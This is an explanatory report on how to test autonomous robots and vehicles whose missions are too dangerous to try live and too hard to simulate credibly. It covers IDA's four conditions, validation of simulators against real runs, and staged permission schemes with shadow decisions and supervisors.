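# Testing AI systems for dangerous missions that cannot be simulated well enough

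## Which systems and missions raise the problem

Some autonomous machines are too dangerous to test in real use and too hard to simulate credibly. Testers can only learn how such a machine behaves by running it, but a trial among real patients, casualties or bystanders may kill someone before the testers learn much. Testing in a computer model, or on a site where nobody can get hurt, is safe, but the results may not hold in the surroundings where the machine will work. The problem arises in surgery, rescue work and war, and in a milder form on public roads.

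A system can be autonomous without raising this problem. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) wrote *Trustworthy Autonomy* for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the US government on security questions. They call anything autonomous that makes decisions from information about its environment within the limits of a given task, a definition that includes landmines. Much of their advice follows testers' existing routine: list the tasks, choose outcomes to measure, work out which conditions affect those outcomes, and pick test points that allow testers to infer performance in between. This routine is expensive for systems that lives depend on. In *Assured Autonomy*, a talk for the US nuclear regulator, Kuhn said verification accounts for 88% of the cost of life-critical aviation software, compared with about half for consumer software, and that autonomy makes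 verification even harder.

For one group of systems Porter and colleagues thought that testers would need a different approach. These systems meet four conditions at once:

- The mission consists of different tasks that rely on different skills.
- Failure carries a high risk of real harm to people.
- Simulation would not give enough assurance.
- The system has not yet shown enough in the real world for anyone to trust it with people.

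The paper called them Varied, Safety Critical, Autonomous Robotic Intelligences (Vari-SCARI) systems, a name it coined. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) doesn't include the name in its list of acronyms, but it does recommend certifying autonomous systems task by task.

### Why all four conditions have to hold

IDA's example is a robot that would fully replace a neurosurgeon. It would have to diagnose the patient, plan the treatment and operate, and a mistake at any of these steps would put the patient in grave danger. Brains differ from person to person in their structure, the paths of their blood vessels and the functions of each region, and the same disease can look quite different in two patients. A simulator would have to reproduce this variation as well as the physics of instruments in tissue, where millimeters matter.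 Porter and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to validate such a simulator as a full substitute for live surgery. Because the robot is new, there is also no record of its past operations to rely on.

Porter and colleagues argue that systems of this kind are often the most desirable uses of complex autonomy. In their example, hospitals could quickly copy a robot surgeon's skills to other robots, which might make care more consistent and cut the cost of training new doctors. This is a fair reply to the objection that nobody should build such a system only if there is some way to get the evidence without sacrificing the early patients.

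If any one of the conditions is missing, testers have a problem they know how to handle, though the testing may be expensive. The paper does not discuss what happens when each condition is missing, but examples elsewhere in it illustrate most of these cases.

An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a set speed and altitude could kill everyone on board if it failed. But it has only one job, with an obvious measure of success, and Porter and colleagues suspect that it is harder to build than to test. Testing is harder when a system has several different jobs, because success at one skill is poor evidence about another. If a hospital robot both diagnoses patients and operates on them, a hundred correct diagnoses don't show how it will handle a bleeding artery, and a wrong diagnosis can lead it to perform the wrong operation, however skilled its surgery.

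When nobody can get hurt, testers can run the system until they have enough evidence. The programs that learned to play Go and the video game Dota 2 faced more possible situations than any tester could list. Porter and colleagues conclude that such programs need roughly as much testing as they had training. That is a lot of testing, but the results are easy to score as wins or losses, and a failure means only a lost game.

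A pressure mine is lethal, and still no tester has to watch people step on it. Engineers understand very well what sets it off, so they can infer how it will behave in conditions that they have never tried. Porter and colleagues compare it with a mine that combines data from several kinds of sensor. Both make the same decision, whether a valid target is present, but with the complex mine the understanding no longer fills the gaps between the measurements. (A mine also has only one task, so the case is not a pure one.)

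The remaining factor is the missing track record, and the best contrast is with a human. An experienced neurosurgeon performs varied tasks, can kill a patient with a slip, and could not have qualified on a simulator alone, yet hospitals trust the surgeon because of years of past work. Bieber, McAnally and Freeman point out in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* that if one thinks of a soldier as a system the military acquires, each unit arrives with decades of field testing, from a production line that has gone through tens of thousands of redesigns. A surgical robot with several thousand well-documented operations would be in much the same position as the surgeon, and a hospital could track its complication rates in the same way.

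The missing record is also the only condition a test program can change directly. The mission determines the tasks and the danger, and no one can produce a credible simulator of the human brain on demand. IDA therefore proposes building the record in steps, much as hospitals do with medical residents.

Two of the conditions depend on the word "enough", and the paper sets no threshold for either, so someone has to judge each program. The people who run the programs have not reliably disclosed their use of AI. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programs to report whether they involved AI, none reported that they did, but the center itself counted several hundred. Porter and colleagues say budgets or politics may have influenced the result. Five years later, there was still a call for a shared way to recognize the difficult cases. The Center for a New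 American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the department develop a set of common characteristics of systems that raise new assurance problems (CNAS, 2025).

IDA wrote for the military, but its four conditions can apply to civilian systems too. The driverless car is the most advanced civilian case, and Sifakis and Harel (2023) use it as the main illustration of how hard it is to move from automation to autonomy. It fits the conditions less well than the surgeon does, since driving is arguably one skill used in endlessly varied surroundings, but regulators have met much the same difficulty. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that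 manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria and must keep monitoring the vehicles in service. The proposal for a companion regulation, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world testing together. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case for safety and the monitoring than on strict test methods with a pass mark, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. One would expect such rules if regulators doubted that any fixed test before release could establish whether a vehicle is safe.

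### Simulation, controlled sites and live operation

In a simulation, a model replaces one or more physical parts of a test. Everything may be digital, with the control software steering a modeled vehicle down a modeled street. Alternatively, a real sensor or a whole real vehicle may take its inputs from a virtual world. DGITM's *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023), a guide from the French transport ministry, lists the advantages of simulation. Testers can try many combinations of conditions, repeat them at will, and include situations too dangerous to stage on a track or a public road. They can also draw the details of each scenario at random, so that nobody can tune the system to a known set of tests.

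Simulated tests show how the system behaves in the model. To find out whether the model resembles the world, testers have to run the same scenarios physically and compare the results. Because simulations cover far more scenarios than a track can, DGITM expects testers to do this only for a smaller, representative subset, so many simulated results rest on a few physical checks. Choosing a representative subset is hard for roads, and for brains or collapsed buildings it isn't obvious what "representative" would mean. The Department of Defense guidebook puts the accuracy of the simulated environment first among the method's limits.

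A controlled site is a real place with restricted access, such as a test track, a mock-up of a building or a military range. Testers can run real hardware there under real weight, friction and weather, and can repeat a maneuver closely enough to compare one version of the software with the next. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes closed-course testing as repeatable and reproducible, with precise control of the actors. Testers can also substitute a cheaper machine for the final one. The Department of Defense suggests flying autonomy software first in a small unmanned aircraft, then in a modified fighter, and only then in the aircraft it is meant for, but cautions that results from a stand-in may not carry over to the final platform.

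Testers use stand-ins for people too. Manahan and Forkenbrock (2020), in *Exploring the Practical Limits of Multi-Actor Test Track Evaluations*, list the targets used on test tracks, from balloon cars to articulated pedestrian dummies. If the system being tested classifies what its sensors detect, its response to a dummy can be hard to interpret. Porter and colleagues imagine an autonomous fighter that meets F-35s playing the enemy in an exercise and takes no offensive action. It may have malfunctioned, or it may have correctly identified the F-35s as friendly. Similarly, a robot that rolls past a mannequin on the floor has either missed a casualty or correctly found that there was none. Porter and colleagues suggest building systems so that testers can change the label from mannequin to living person partway through the processing and watch what the rest of the software does. They call this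 much better than no realism at all. A much stronger claim would be hard to justify, because relabeling skips the step of recognizing a person.

Live operation means the real mission, with people whose safety depends on the outcome. (The Department of Defense uses "live" more broadly, for any test of actual systems in real-world environments, prototypes included.) Live operation exposes the system to combinations of circumstances that nobody thought to write into a scenario, and it alone shows how often the system harms people in use. Stefano Ammirati of the international motoring federation, commenting on the UN rules in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, expected the true test of driverless systems to come from operational experience. But testers cannot choose what happens in live operation and can seldom restage it, and failures injure real people.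 DGITM concludes that no single method suffices and that testers should move back and forth among them. Testers cannot yet fully follow this advice for a system that meets the four conditions, because nobody can yet justify putting it into live operation.

### A rescue robot, and the terms that go with it

A hypothetical robot that rescues casualties from damaged buildings meets all four conditions. After an earthquake or a gas explosion, it searches the building, reports where the casualties are, assesses their injuries, delivers supplies such as water and dressings, applies a tourniquet to a badly bleeding limb, and moves people out. These tasks require quite different skills. A person the robot overlooks may die under the rubble, and dragging out a casualty with a broken neck may paralyze or kill them. No two buildings collapse in the same way, and a simulator would need to model the mechanics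 of loose debris and the behavior of frightened, injured people. The robot also starts with no record of real rescues.

A *capability* is one of the robot's tasks that testers can test, and an authority can permit, separately from the others. Finding casualties is one capability and moving them is another. Porter and colleagues similarly define autonomy for a task rather than for a whole machine. For example, a mine-clearing system might choose its own path and judge which objects are mines, while a human decides whether to remove a mine. The *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions and uses for which the system has permission, such as brick houses of up to three floors with no fire burning. A robot may have permission to find casualties in such a house but not to enter a burning factory for the same purpose.

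*Staged testing* is real-world testing that starts with low-risk capabilities under close supervision and widens as evidence accumulates. Porter and colleagues call it graded autonomy. It is often combined with *limited capability fielding*, which puts a system into real use with only some of its capabilities enabled. The disabled capabilities are finished but not yet permitted, whereas engineers usually add features as they complete them. A disabled capability can still produce evidence through *shadow decisions*, which are decisions the system would have taken but had no permission to carry out. For example, the robot might find a man with a bleeding leg and record that it would have put a tourniquet on his left thigh.

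When the robot acts, a *supervisor* watches it and can stop or override it. Defense testers call this person a human "on the loop", as distinct from a human "in the loop", whose judgment is an integral part of how the system works. A *runtime monitor* is simpler, better-verified software that takes control when the system leaves set limits. For example, it might halt the robot when the floor tilts beyond a certain angle. The Department of Defense glossary uses "runtime monitoring" to mean only watching, but the monitor described here also takes over. An *intervention* is any occasion when a supervisor or runtime monitor takes over.

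A *hazardous event* is one that harmed someone or could readily have done so, such as rubble falling within arm's length of a casualty because the robot pushed against a wall. It has to be defined before the test, because people who have just watched a near miss can usually find a reason not to count it. A *gate* is a decision point, with criteria fixed in advance, at which the responsible authority widens, holds or withdraws the system's permission. A *regression test* repeats earlier tests after a change to check that nothing has become worse. Porter and colleagues warn that changing one decision process can require retesting others that testers have already certified. For example, retraining the robot's vision software to find casualties under dust may also change how the robot selects where to grip someone it is about to move.

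## Deciding whether simulation is enough

Whether simulation is enough depends on what testers want to conclude. A simulator may be good enough for finding faults in a rescue robot's steering software but useless for estimating how often the robot will injure someone. Testers therefore have to judge the simulator separately for each conclusion. They can list what it must reproduce, compare its results with real runs of the same tests, and then write down which conclusions it can be used to support.

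### The three steps

A good starting point for the list comes from Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies of how simulated driving tests differ from real ones. They divide a test into six parts:

- the scenario, meaning the road and conditions such as weather
- the actors, meaning other road users and how they behave
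- perception, meaning what the sensors deliver
- localization, meaning the vehicle's estimate of its own position
- actuation, meaning steering, braking and the vehicle's physical response
- the onboard computer and the driving software

For the rescue robot, the scenario is the damaged building with its dust, darkness and loose rubble, and the actors are mostly casualties. What the simulator has to reproduce depends on the capability being tested. It has to reproduce what a thermal camera picks up from a half-buried arm to test how well the robot finds casualties from a doorway, but it can treat the rubble as fixed. It has to reproduce the weight and friction of the debris and the way an injured body bends to test how the robot moves casualties.

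To compare the simulator with reality, testers run the same software through corresponding scenes in both, with the same definition of failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues want them to report two kinds of disagreement separately. False alarms, where a test fails in simulation but passes in reality, waste engineers' time. The reverse creates false confidence, which for a rescue robot could lead to a death. A single agreement rate hides this difference. If the robot fails 5% of its real tests, a simulator that never predicts a failure agrees with reality 95% of the time but misses every failure.

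The matched tests should include some close to the line between passing and failing. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that more lifelike images may leave a vehicle's behavior unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the result when the vehicle is about to brake. Testers also need real runs that nobody used to tune the simulator, or the simulator will look more accurate than it is. The Department of Defense guidebook says the simulator should match the spread of the real results as well as their average. A simulation might get a tourniquet's average tension right but leave out the cases where the real robot leaves one far too loose. The guidebook also recommends simulators that the government owns, so that the developer's goals don't influence the evaluation.

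The last step is to state what the comparison supports. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish four uses of simulation, each of which requires different evidence. If testers only want to find failures, it is enough for a good share of the simulated failures to be real. If they want to compare two versions of the software, the simulator must rank them correctly, even if its absolute figures are wrong. If they want a pass or fail verdict, software that passes a test in simulation must also pass it in reality. To estimate the risk in operation, testers also need to know how often each situation occurs, which they can't learn from tests designed to provoke failures.

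The written statement should name the conditions of the comparison, since good agreement in dry brick houses is weak evidence of agreement in wet concrete ones. Testers should also review the statement when the system or the simulator changes. If they cannot support a pass verdict or a risk estimate for a capability that could kill someone, simulation is not enough for that capability. A few dozen matched runs can expose a poor simulator, but because failures are rare, they are too few to show that a simulator misses only one failure in ten thousand.

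A simulator can fall short because there are too many combinations to run, its physics or sensing is inaccurate, its simulated people behave unrealistically, or nobody thought to include some condition. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which of these applies.

### Too many combinations

Suppose ten conditions, such as lighting, dust, floor slope and the casualty's posture, affect the rescue robot, and testers divide each into four levels. That gives 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations. If each took an hour to test live, one robot running nonstop would need about 120 years.

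Simulation is much faster. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, ran 11,160 simulated tests of a search-and-rescue drone in 248 hours on one workstation, or 80 seconds per test. At that rate, the million combinations would still take more than two and a half years. A hundred workstations could finish in about ten days, but each further condition at four levels would quadruple the work, and four levels describe something like dust only crudely.

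Pairwise coverage takes far fewer runs. It requires only that every level of each condition occur at least once with every level of each other condition. For example, testers must try each level of lighting with each level of dust, but they don't have to repeat all of these combinations for every floor slope. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 combinations to cover. Each run covers 45 of them, one for each pair of conditions, so testers need at least 16 runs.

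Twenty-eight runs are enough to cover every combination of levels for any two of the ten four-level conditions, and this can be checked by hand. A standard design does this for five conditions in 16 runs. In those same runs, the sixth condition can copy the level of the first, the seventh the level of the second, and so on up to the tenth. The 16 runs then cover everything except the combinations in which a condition and its copy have different levels. Each of the five condition-and-copy pairs has 12 such combinations, and one extra run can cover one combination for all five pairs at once, so 12 extra runs cover the rest.

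Pairwise testing needs fewer runs, but it can miss failures that need three or more conditions together. Ten conditions form 120 triples, each with 64 combinations of levels, for a total of 7,680 combinations. One run covers 120 of these, so 28 runs cover at most 3,360, less than half. If the robot drops a casualty only when the floor is steep and wet and the casualty is struggling, a complete pairwise test may never produce the accident.

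Chambers and colleagues found a failure of this type. Their drone sometimes ignored the pilot's command to take manual control during takeoff. When the command came in about the first second, the drone ignored it in all 20 simulated runs. Between one and five seconds, the drone ignored it 65% of the time, and between five and ten seconds it always obeyed. This happened because the autopilot begins a takeoff in one mode and then switches to another, and the command worked reliably only after the switch. A tester who tried the command only late in takeoff would have marked that pair as covered and missed the failure.

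Testers could cover all triples instead, which takes at least 64 runs, or all groups of four, which takes at least 256. In another IDA paper, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) doubt that this approach can ever be enough for complex autonomy. They note that such a system's behavior depends on its memory and its internal picture of the world as well as on its current inputs. Its response can also change abruptly between two similar situations, so success at the tested points doesn't guarantee success between them. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows how often the different situations will occur. They make an exception for simple functions with few inputs, such as antilock brakes. They recommend searching efficiently for situations where the system behaves badly.

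Such a search is much more practical in simulation than in live tests, which cover even fewer combinations. The number of combinations is therefore a poor reason to move from simulation to live tests, but it does make passing many simulated tests weaker evidence than it sounds.

### Problems that more runs won't solve

Repeating a simulation reduces the effect of chance, but if the simulated floor has too much grip, the robot won't slip even in a million runs. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. One explained that software simulation may be enough for some functions but cannot reveal hardware failures, delays and other physical effects. The companies therefore connect real computers, and later real vehicles, to the simulated world.

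Greater accuracy can also slow a simulation down. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, precise models of motion and force take more computing, especially on complex terrain. Some decision software runs properly only in real time, so testers who speed up the simulation may no longer be testing the same behavior. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) mentions that simulators typically use general models rather than detailed models of the particular machine, which is another source of error. Engineers can correct this error by measuring the machine.

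Checking one simulator against another costs less than physical testing. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure that occurs in all three of its simulators as a true defect in the driving software, which should filter out the quirks of any single simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues object that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with physical tests. They seem right, since three simulators can easily share an omission, such as the slippery film that wet plaster dust leaves on a floor. *SimFusion* (2026) is more cautious. It pairs a simulator that needs less computation with a more detailed one, and relies on the detailed one wherever the two are likely to disagree, because missed failures are worse than false alarms. But it still judges failures against a simulator rather than physical tests.

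Human behavior is harder to measure than friction. A real casualty may grab the robot's arm, refuse to be moved, or crawl away from the noise, but a scripted casualty does only what the script specifies. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a simulation with an accurate sensor model can still have other road users react unrealistically, which changes what the vehicle does. Of the 235 studies they surveyed, 91 reported no physical equipment, and the realism of simulated traffic was one of the two most common subjects among those 91.

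The Department of Defense guidebook suggests letting real people interact with the system inside a virtual world. This should work well for supervisors, who may watch the real robot on a screen anyway. It will work less well for casualties, because a volunteer in a headset is not in pain and does not expect the ceiling to fall.

Conditions that nobody thought to include are the hardest to deal with, because testers cannot list them. Chambers and colleagues tested a drone whose professional software team had accumulated thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights over 18 months. An automated search later exposed seven failures in how the drone switched between states, only one of which the developers had found. One of the other six arose because the requirements didn't cover a pilot ordering the drone to return home during takeoff. An automated search can therefore uncover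 some omissions, but it can only combine the events and disturbances that its designers gave it.

Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on the safety of aircraft and automated cars, says in Stanford's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments* that one can always run more simulations without a hard guarantee that the model didn't miss something. He recommends rigorous simulation followed by a limited deployment, then using what was learned to improve the simulator before expanding the deployment. He cites the robotaxi company Waymo, which began in a few places such as San Francisco. Real operation doesn't reveal every problem, since the drone team's hundreds of flights had missed most of those failures too.

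### The same tests in simulation and in reality

The most informative comparison of simulated and physical tests comes from Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*. They tested a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a taped track, using a neural network to turn camera images into steering commands. They generated 600 patterns of small noisy spots to lay over the camera image, each meant to disturb the steering, and tried them in a simulator. They then selected 60 to test on the physical robot, half of which had driven the simulated robot off its track. For each of the 60, they compared one physical run with each of two simulated runs.

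The physical robot failed in 58 of the 61 cases (95%) that failed in simulation and in 28 of the 59 (47%) that passed. In this sample, it failed with 43 of the 60 patterns (72%). A simulated pass therefore lowered the chance of a real failure only from 72% to 47%, which is not enough to justify putting a casualty in a robot's arms.

The study doesn't show that simulators generally miss failures this often. The 120 comparisons rest on only 60 physical runs of one robot with one task, and the patterns were meant to cause trouble, so the robot would fail much less often in normal driving. The simulated track was also a large oval, while the real one was a U with tighter turns, where a wobbling robot had less room to recover. This difference may explain some of the missed failures, although the study also suggests sensor noise, friction and lighting as causes. But the imbalance between the two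 rates is large. There is also some support for using the simulator to rank problems, because among the patterns that caused failures in both settings, those that did so sooner in simulation tended to do so sooner in reality, with a correlation of 0.62.

Chambers and colleagues tested only whether failures in simulation also occur in real flight. Of their 11,160 simulated tests, 77 ended in failure, and they grouped these into 11 distinct cases. Three were mistakes in the automatic scoring. They recreated six of the other eight cases with a real six-rotor drone, and the failure recurred in four. In one of these, the drone switched back and forth between flying and landing, and the pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. The two failures that did not recur both involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross, and the researchers concluded that the simulator modeled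 it poorly.

They did not fly the tests that had passed in simulation, so their study cannot show how many failures the simulator missed. They also left out one failure because it might have crashed the drone and another because they couldn't easily control the GPS signal outdoors. This difficulty will be common, because testers most need to know whether the simulator is right for the most dangerous tests, which are also the hardest to justify repeating in reality.

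*FlightDiffusion* (2025) reports the most favorable result. It tested a drone on nine maneuvers, including tunnel flight, collision avoidance and landing, twenty times each in a simulator and twenty times each in reality, and concluded that overall performance in the two was statistically equivalent. This is encouraging for estimating average success rates, but the paper compared rates, not individual tests, so it doesn't show whether the simulator predicted which flights would fail. It also used an analysis of variance, which tests for differences, and finding none is weaker evidence than showing that any difference is too small to matter.

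There is a great deal of research on full-size vehicles, but most of it doesn't measure failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found that 26 measured collisions or crashes, and only eight measured pass and fail rates or how often the automated system disengaged. They call for shared collections of paired runs that report all four outcomes, as the LeoRover study does.

None of the three robot studies involved gripping or lifting anything. When the rescue robot drags a casualty, the outcome depends on contact forces that don't arise when a rover drives on a track or a drone flies. Its testers would need their own matched runs, beginning with a dummy fitted with force sensors. For now, the evidence supports using simulators to find failures and gives some support to using them for ranking, but it does not support treating a simulated pass as permission to proceed with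 a dangerous capability.

### Learned world models

The best argument against this conclusion is that simulators are changing. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to generate what a machine's sensors would receive, including after the machine acts. Engineers no longer have to model every surface and reflection by hand, because the network learns from the recordings how the world looks. If the recordings show people, it can also learn how people move. Users can ask for variations that nobody recorded. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite Waymo's announcement of a world model that generates controllable scenes for several sensors at once. A model like this could improve both the simulated sensing and the simulated human behavior, and it might produce some situations that testers hadn't thought of.

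The strength of this argument depends on what the validation measured. In the driving survey, 18 studies compared the overall statistics of generated images or video with those of real ones, and 12 used a learned measure of how similar two images look. These scores measure how realistic the scenes look, not whether a driving system makes the same decisions in a generated scene as in the real one. They also barely reflect errors in rare, dangerous events, since a few badly generated accidents will hardly change an average over thousands of ordinary frames.

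Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a model matching its recordings may still be wrong once the vehicle leaves the recorded path. This matters most in an emergency, when the vehicle swerves but the recording shows only what happened to a car that drove straight on. The researchers want evaluations to check whether generated scenes remain correct from new viewpoints and consistent over time, whether other road users react plausibly, and whether the different sensors agree.

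*FlightDiffusion* presents a model that generates first-person flight video for training drones, but it does not supply the missing evidence that generated video is valid for testing them. Its good result came from comparing real flights with a conventional simulator, and its nine maneuvers did not include rare emergencies.

World models for such emergencies seem very hard to validate without real examples to compare them with. Recordings from inside collapsing buildings are scarce, and a model trained on few of them must largely extrapolate. It may generate a convincing picture of a concrete slab but wrongly predict whether the slab will slide when the robot leans on it. World models could well make simulation good enough for some capabilities, more likely for finding casualties than for moving them. Testers should put world models through the same matched comparison as any other simulator.

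### What simulation still does well

The Department of Defense guidebook describes simulation as most effective when it complements live testing, and the LeoRover result suggests how to divide testing between the two. When 95% of simulated failures are real, engineers can reasonably fix a version that fails in simulation before testing it live, although a few of those failures will be false alarms. Passing in simulation is enough to justify a live test, but not deployment.

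ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, already screens its software this way. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes a set of tools that the company tried for six months. The tools found weaknesses that manual testing had missed and let engineers compare software versions on identical tests. The company then made them a required check before each release. A later version cut the time for a full set of tests from hours to minutes, so engineers could use it on new models early in development.

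Simulation is also useful for rehearsal. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends that operators begin training in simulators while engineers are still refining the system. A supervisor could practice stopping the rescue robot fifty times before its first live trial, including in situations too dangerous to stage. The test crew can rehearse as well. When Chambers and colleagues' drone nearly crashed, the crew was trying to reproduce a failure they had already seen in simulation, so they had reason to be ready. The guidebook also suggests using simulation to work out which live tests would be most informative, which is valuable when each live test puts somebody at risk.

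Finally, testers can use simulation to replay incidents. Surrealist, one of the tools that MazraehKhatiri describes, starts from the log of a real run, including the robot's path and sensor readings. It searches for a simulated scene in which the robot behaves as it did in reality, then alters the scene to create harder variants. If the rescue robot gets stuck under a fallen beam, testers could recreate the beam and then try it lower, at another angle, or in thicker dust. They can also recreate the scene of a supervisor's intervention to find out what the robot would have done without it.

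Replay takes some work. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports engineers' views of Surrealist, and 37% of participants rated the effort of turning a real problem into a simulated one as high. They still valued the resulting tests and said the simulated failures matched those on real robots, but one participant would repeat the tests in the real world to check how the robot behaves.

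## How a staged program is laid out

When simulation is not enough, a system has to start real work before anyone has full evidence that it is safe. Porter and colleagues point out that hospitals have the same problem with residents, who have qualified as doctors but are still training in a specialty. A resident begins with lower-risk tasks while an experienced doctor watches, ready to intervene. The resident may not yet perform riskier tasks, but the supervisor may ask what he or she would do for the current patient. As residents show competence, they do the easier tasks with less supervision and begin the harder ones under close supervision. IDA recommends adopting this practice nearly in full for systems that meet its four conditions, along with limited capability fielding.

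### IDA's scheme

The paper's example is an autonomous fighter aircraft built for several roles. The program would run roughly as follows:

1. Developers build and train all of the aircraft's capabilities, including those it may not use for years.
2. Testers choose the useful capability that carries the lowest risk, in this case reconnaissance, and test it formally. The authority then permits the aircraft to fly reconnaissance and nothing else.
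3. On real reconnaissance flights and in exercises, the aircraft also works out what it would have done with a disabled capability, such as electronic attack on enemy equipment. If it passes a radar station, it records whether it would have attacked, and flies on.
4. Evaluators study these shadow decisions much as a senior doctor listens to a resident's answers. If the decisions are good enough, the authority permits electronic attack, but a human must approve each engagement.
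5. The cycle repeats. The aircraft earns more independence in electronic attack while it records shadow decisions for something more dangerous.

Each permission in this scheme specifies a task and a degree of supervision, which can change separately. For example, when the aircraft begins electronic attack, a human approves every engagement, even if nobody is watching its reconnaissance closely any more. Porter and colleagues let evaluators raise the risk of the task, lower the supervision, or do both. Doing both in one step seems unwise, because if performance gets worse, testers will have trouble telling which change caused it.

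Developers can freeze the aircraft's decision software for a whole stage, whereas residents keep learning as they work. All the evidence from that stage then concerns a single version of the software.

The aircraft must also be designed to record its own decisions and the conditions in which it made them. Porter and colleagues see no other feasible way to get the data. Recording is easier if the software consists of separate modules. When one large neural network turns sensor data directly into movements, it is hard to tell where to read off a decision. A developer who doesn't plan for recording until the first field trial may have to rebuild much of the system.

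The recordings should show both what the system did and why. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) describes a related IDA idea, evidence-based licensure, in which an authority licenses a system within limits identified during testing, and evidence accumulates through development and use. Tate gives the example of a vehicle that is supposed to avoid trees. If it hits one, testers should be able to tell whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognize it, did not understand that trees are solid, planned a bad path, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. Testers should also be able to explain successes. A rescue robot may stay out of a burning room because it detected the fire or because it never noticed the door, and only the first is a reason to trust it near fires.

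### How this differs from ordinary incremental release

Military systems have long entered service before they were fully capable. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the US Air Force's usual process. Developmental tests check the engineering, then operational tests check whether representative users can accomplish the mission. A system that passes both goes into service. The Air Force declares an initial operating capability when an ordinary unit can use the system effectively, and a full operational capability when the system can perform all its intended missions, often several years later.

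In IDA's scheme, unlike this kind of incremental release, the next capability is already developed and needs only approval. A program can combine the two approaches, for example by adding a new sensor later.

Shadow decisions from unfinished attack software provide little evidence about the finished version. If the software is complete, the decisions come from the same program that the authority will later be asked to permit. The authority can also widen the permission without a change to the code. An incremental release adds modules and so requires regression tests, which Porter and colleagues see no clear way to do robustly, cheaply and quickly. Keeping the software fixed avoids some of this work but not all of it, because a capability that starts to act changes the situations that the rest of the system encounters. For example, once the rescue robot begins to carry casualties, it has to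 find its way out with a heavy and possibly struggling load.

The disadvantage is that the developer has to finish the most dangerous capabilities before the safest one enters service, and may pay for software that is never permitted to run. People may also be tempted to switch on a capability that is finished but disabled. An incident commander whose crew cannot reach a trapped child, for example, may want to use the robot's lifting function without permission. Testers therefore need to check that the lock on a disabled capability works and decide beforehand who, if anyone, may open it.

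### Three other ways to widen permission

IDA's scheme widens the set of tasks and reduces supervision. Other designs differ in what they widen. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that regulators revise the uses and contexts in which a system may operate. Flight testers practice envelope expansion, which O'Connor's *The Right Stuff for AI* suggests as a lesson for AI developers. Surgeons have the IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study), which first appeared in 2009.

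| Design | What widens | What triggers the widening |
|---|---|---|
| IDA's scheme | Tasks, and independence from the supervisor | Safe work on permitted tasks and good shadow decisions on the next one |
| Dynamic certification | Pairs of a use and a context | Acceptable risk in a model that agrees with real tests |
| Envelope expansion | Physical conditions, such as speed and altitude | Safe behavior in the previous, milder conditions |
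| IDEAL | Patients, surgeons and hospitals | An answer to the question set for the current stage |

#### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis and colleagues would certify a system for specific uses in specific contexts, such as delivering packages in a suburb, rather than give it a single yes or no. Regulators would revise the list of certified uses and contexts as they learn more. The proposal follows the model of drug regulation, in which the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited uses under careful oversight, then approves broader uses as monitoring and further studies show that it is safe and effective.

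Testing proceeds in three stages. *Early-phase testing* takes place in a laboratory or another highly controlled setting. Designers check that the parts work together as intended, and build a model that covers the system, the contexts it should handle, the behavior that counts as success in each, and the variations it should tolerate. In *transitional testing*, the system works in real surroundings under tight control, such as an industrial park with little public traffic. Testers put it in difficult situations to find out where it fails. In *confirmatory testing*, the system operates under close monitoring, with only the restrictions in its certificate. Testers measure its reliability and look for cases where it does what its designers specified but not what its users want. For example, a rescue robot might leave a conscious casualty to search for others when the fire crew expected it to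 stay.

A program can move back to an earlier stage, as the paper illustrates with a delivery drone. If the drone loses its wireless connection, it has to land on the spot, where it might hit a delivery robot. At first the designers don't know how likely the connection is to drop or to return, so they assume that the two probabilities are equal. Under that assumption, the drone in their model can deliver its package without hitting the robot at least about 93% of the time. If field tests then show that the probabilities differ, the designers return to the first stage and recalculate with two separate values. They might decide to allow the drone only where the probability of losing the connection is at most 15%. A suburb might meet that limit, but a city, where concrete buildings weaken the signal, might not until someone adds signal towers or a better radio.

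The designers could also have the drone fly from roof to roof, where no robot can be underneath. In the model, this works however unreliable the connection is, but the drone may have to wait so long on a roof that the designers need to add its battery to the model. (The model is a simple grid of street intersections, so the 93% illustrates the method and is not an estimate for any real drone.)

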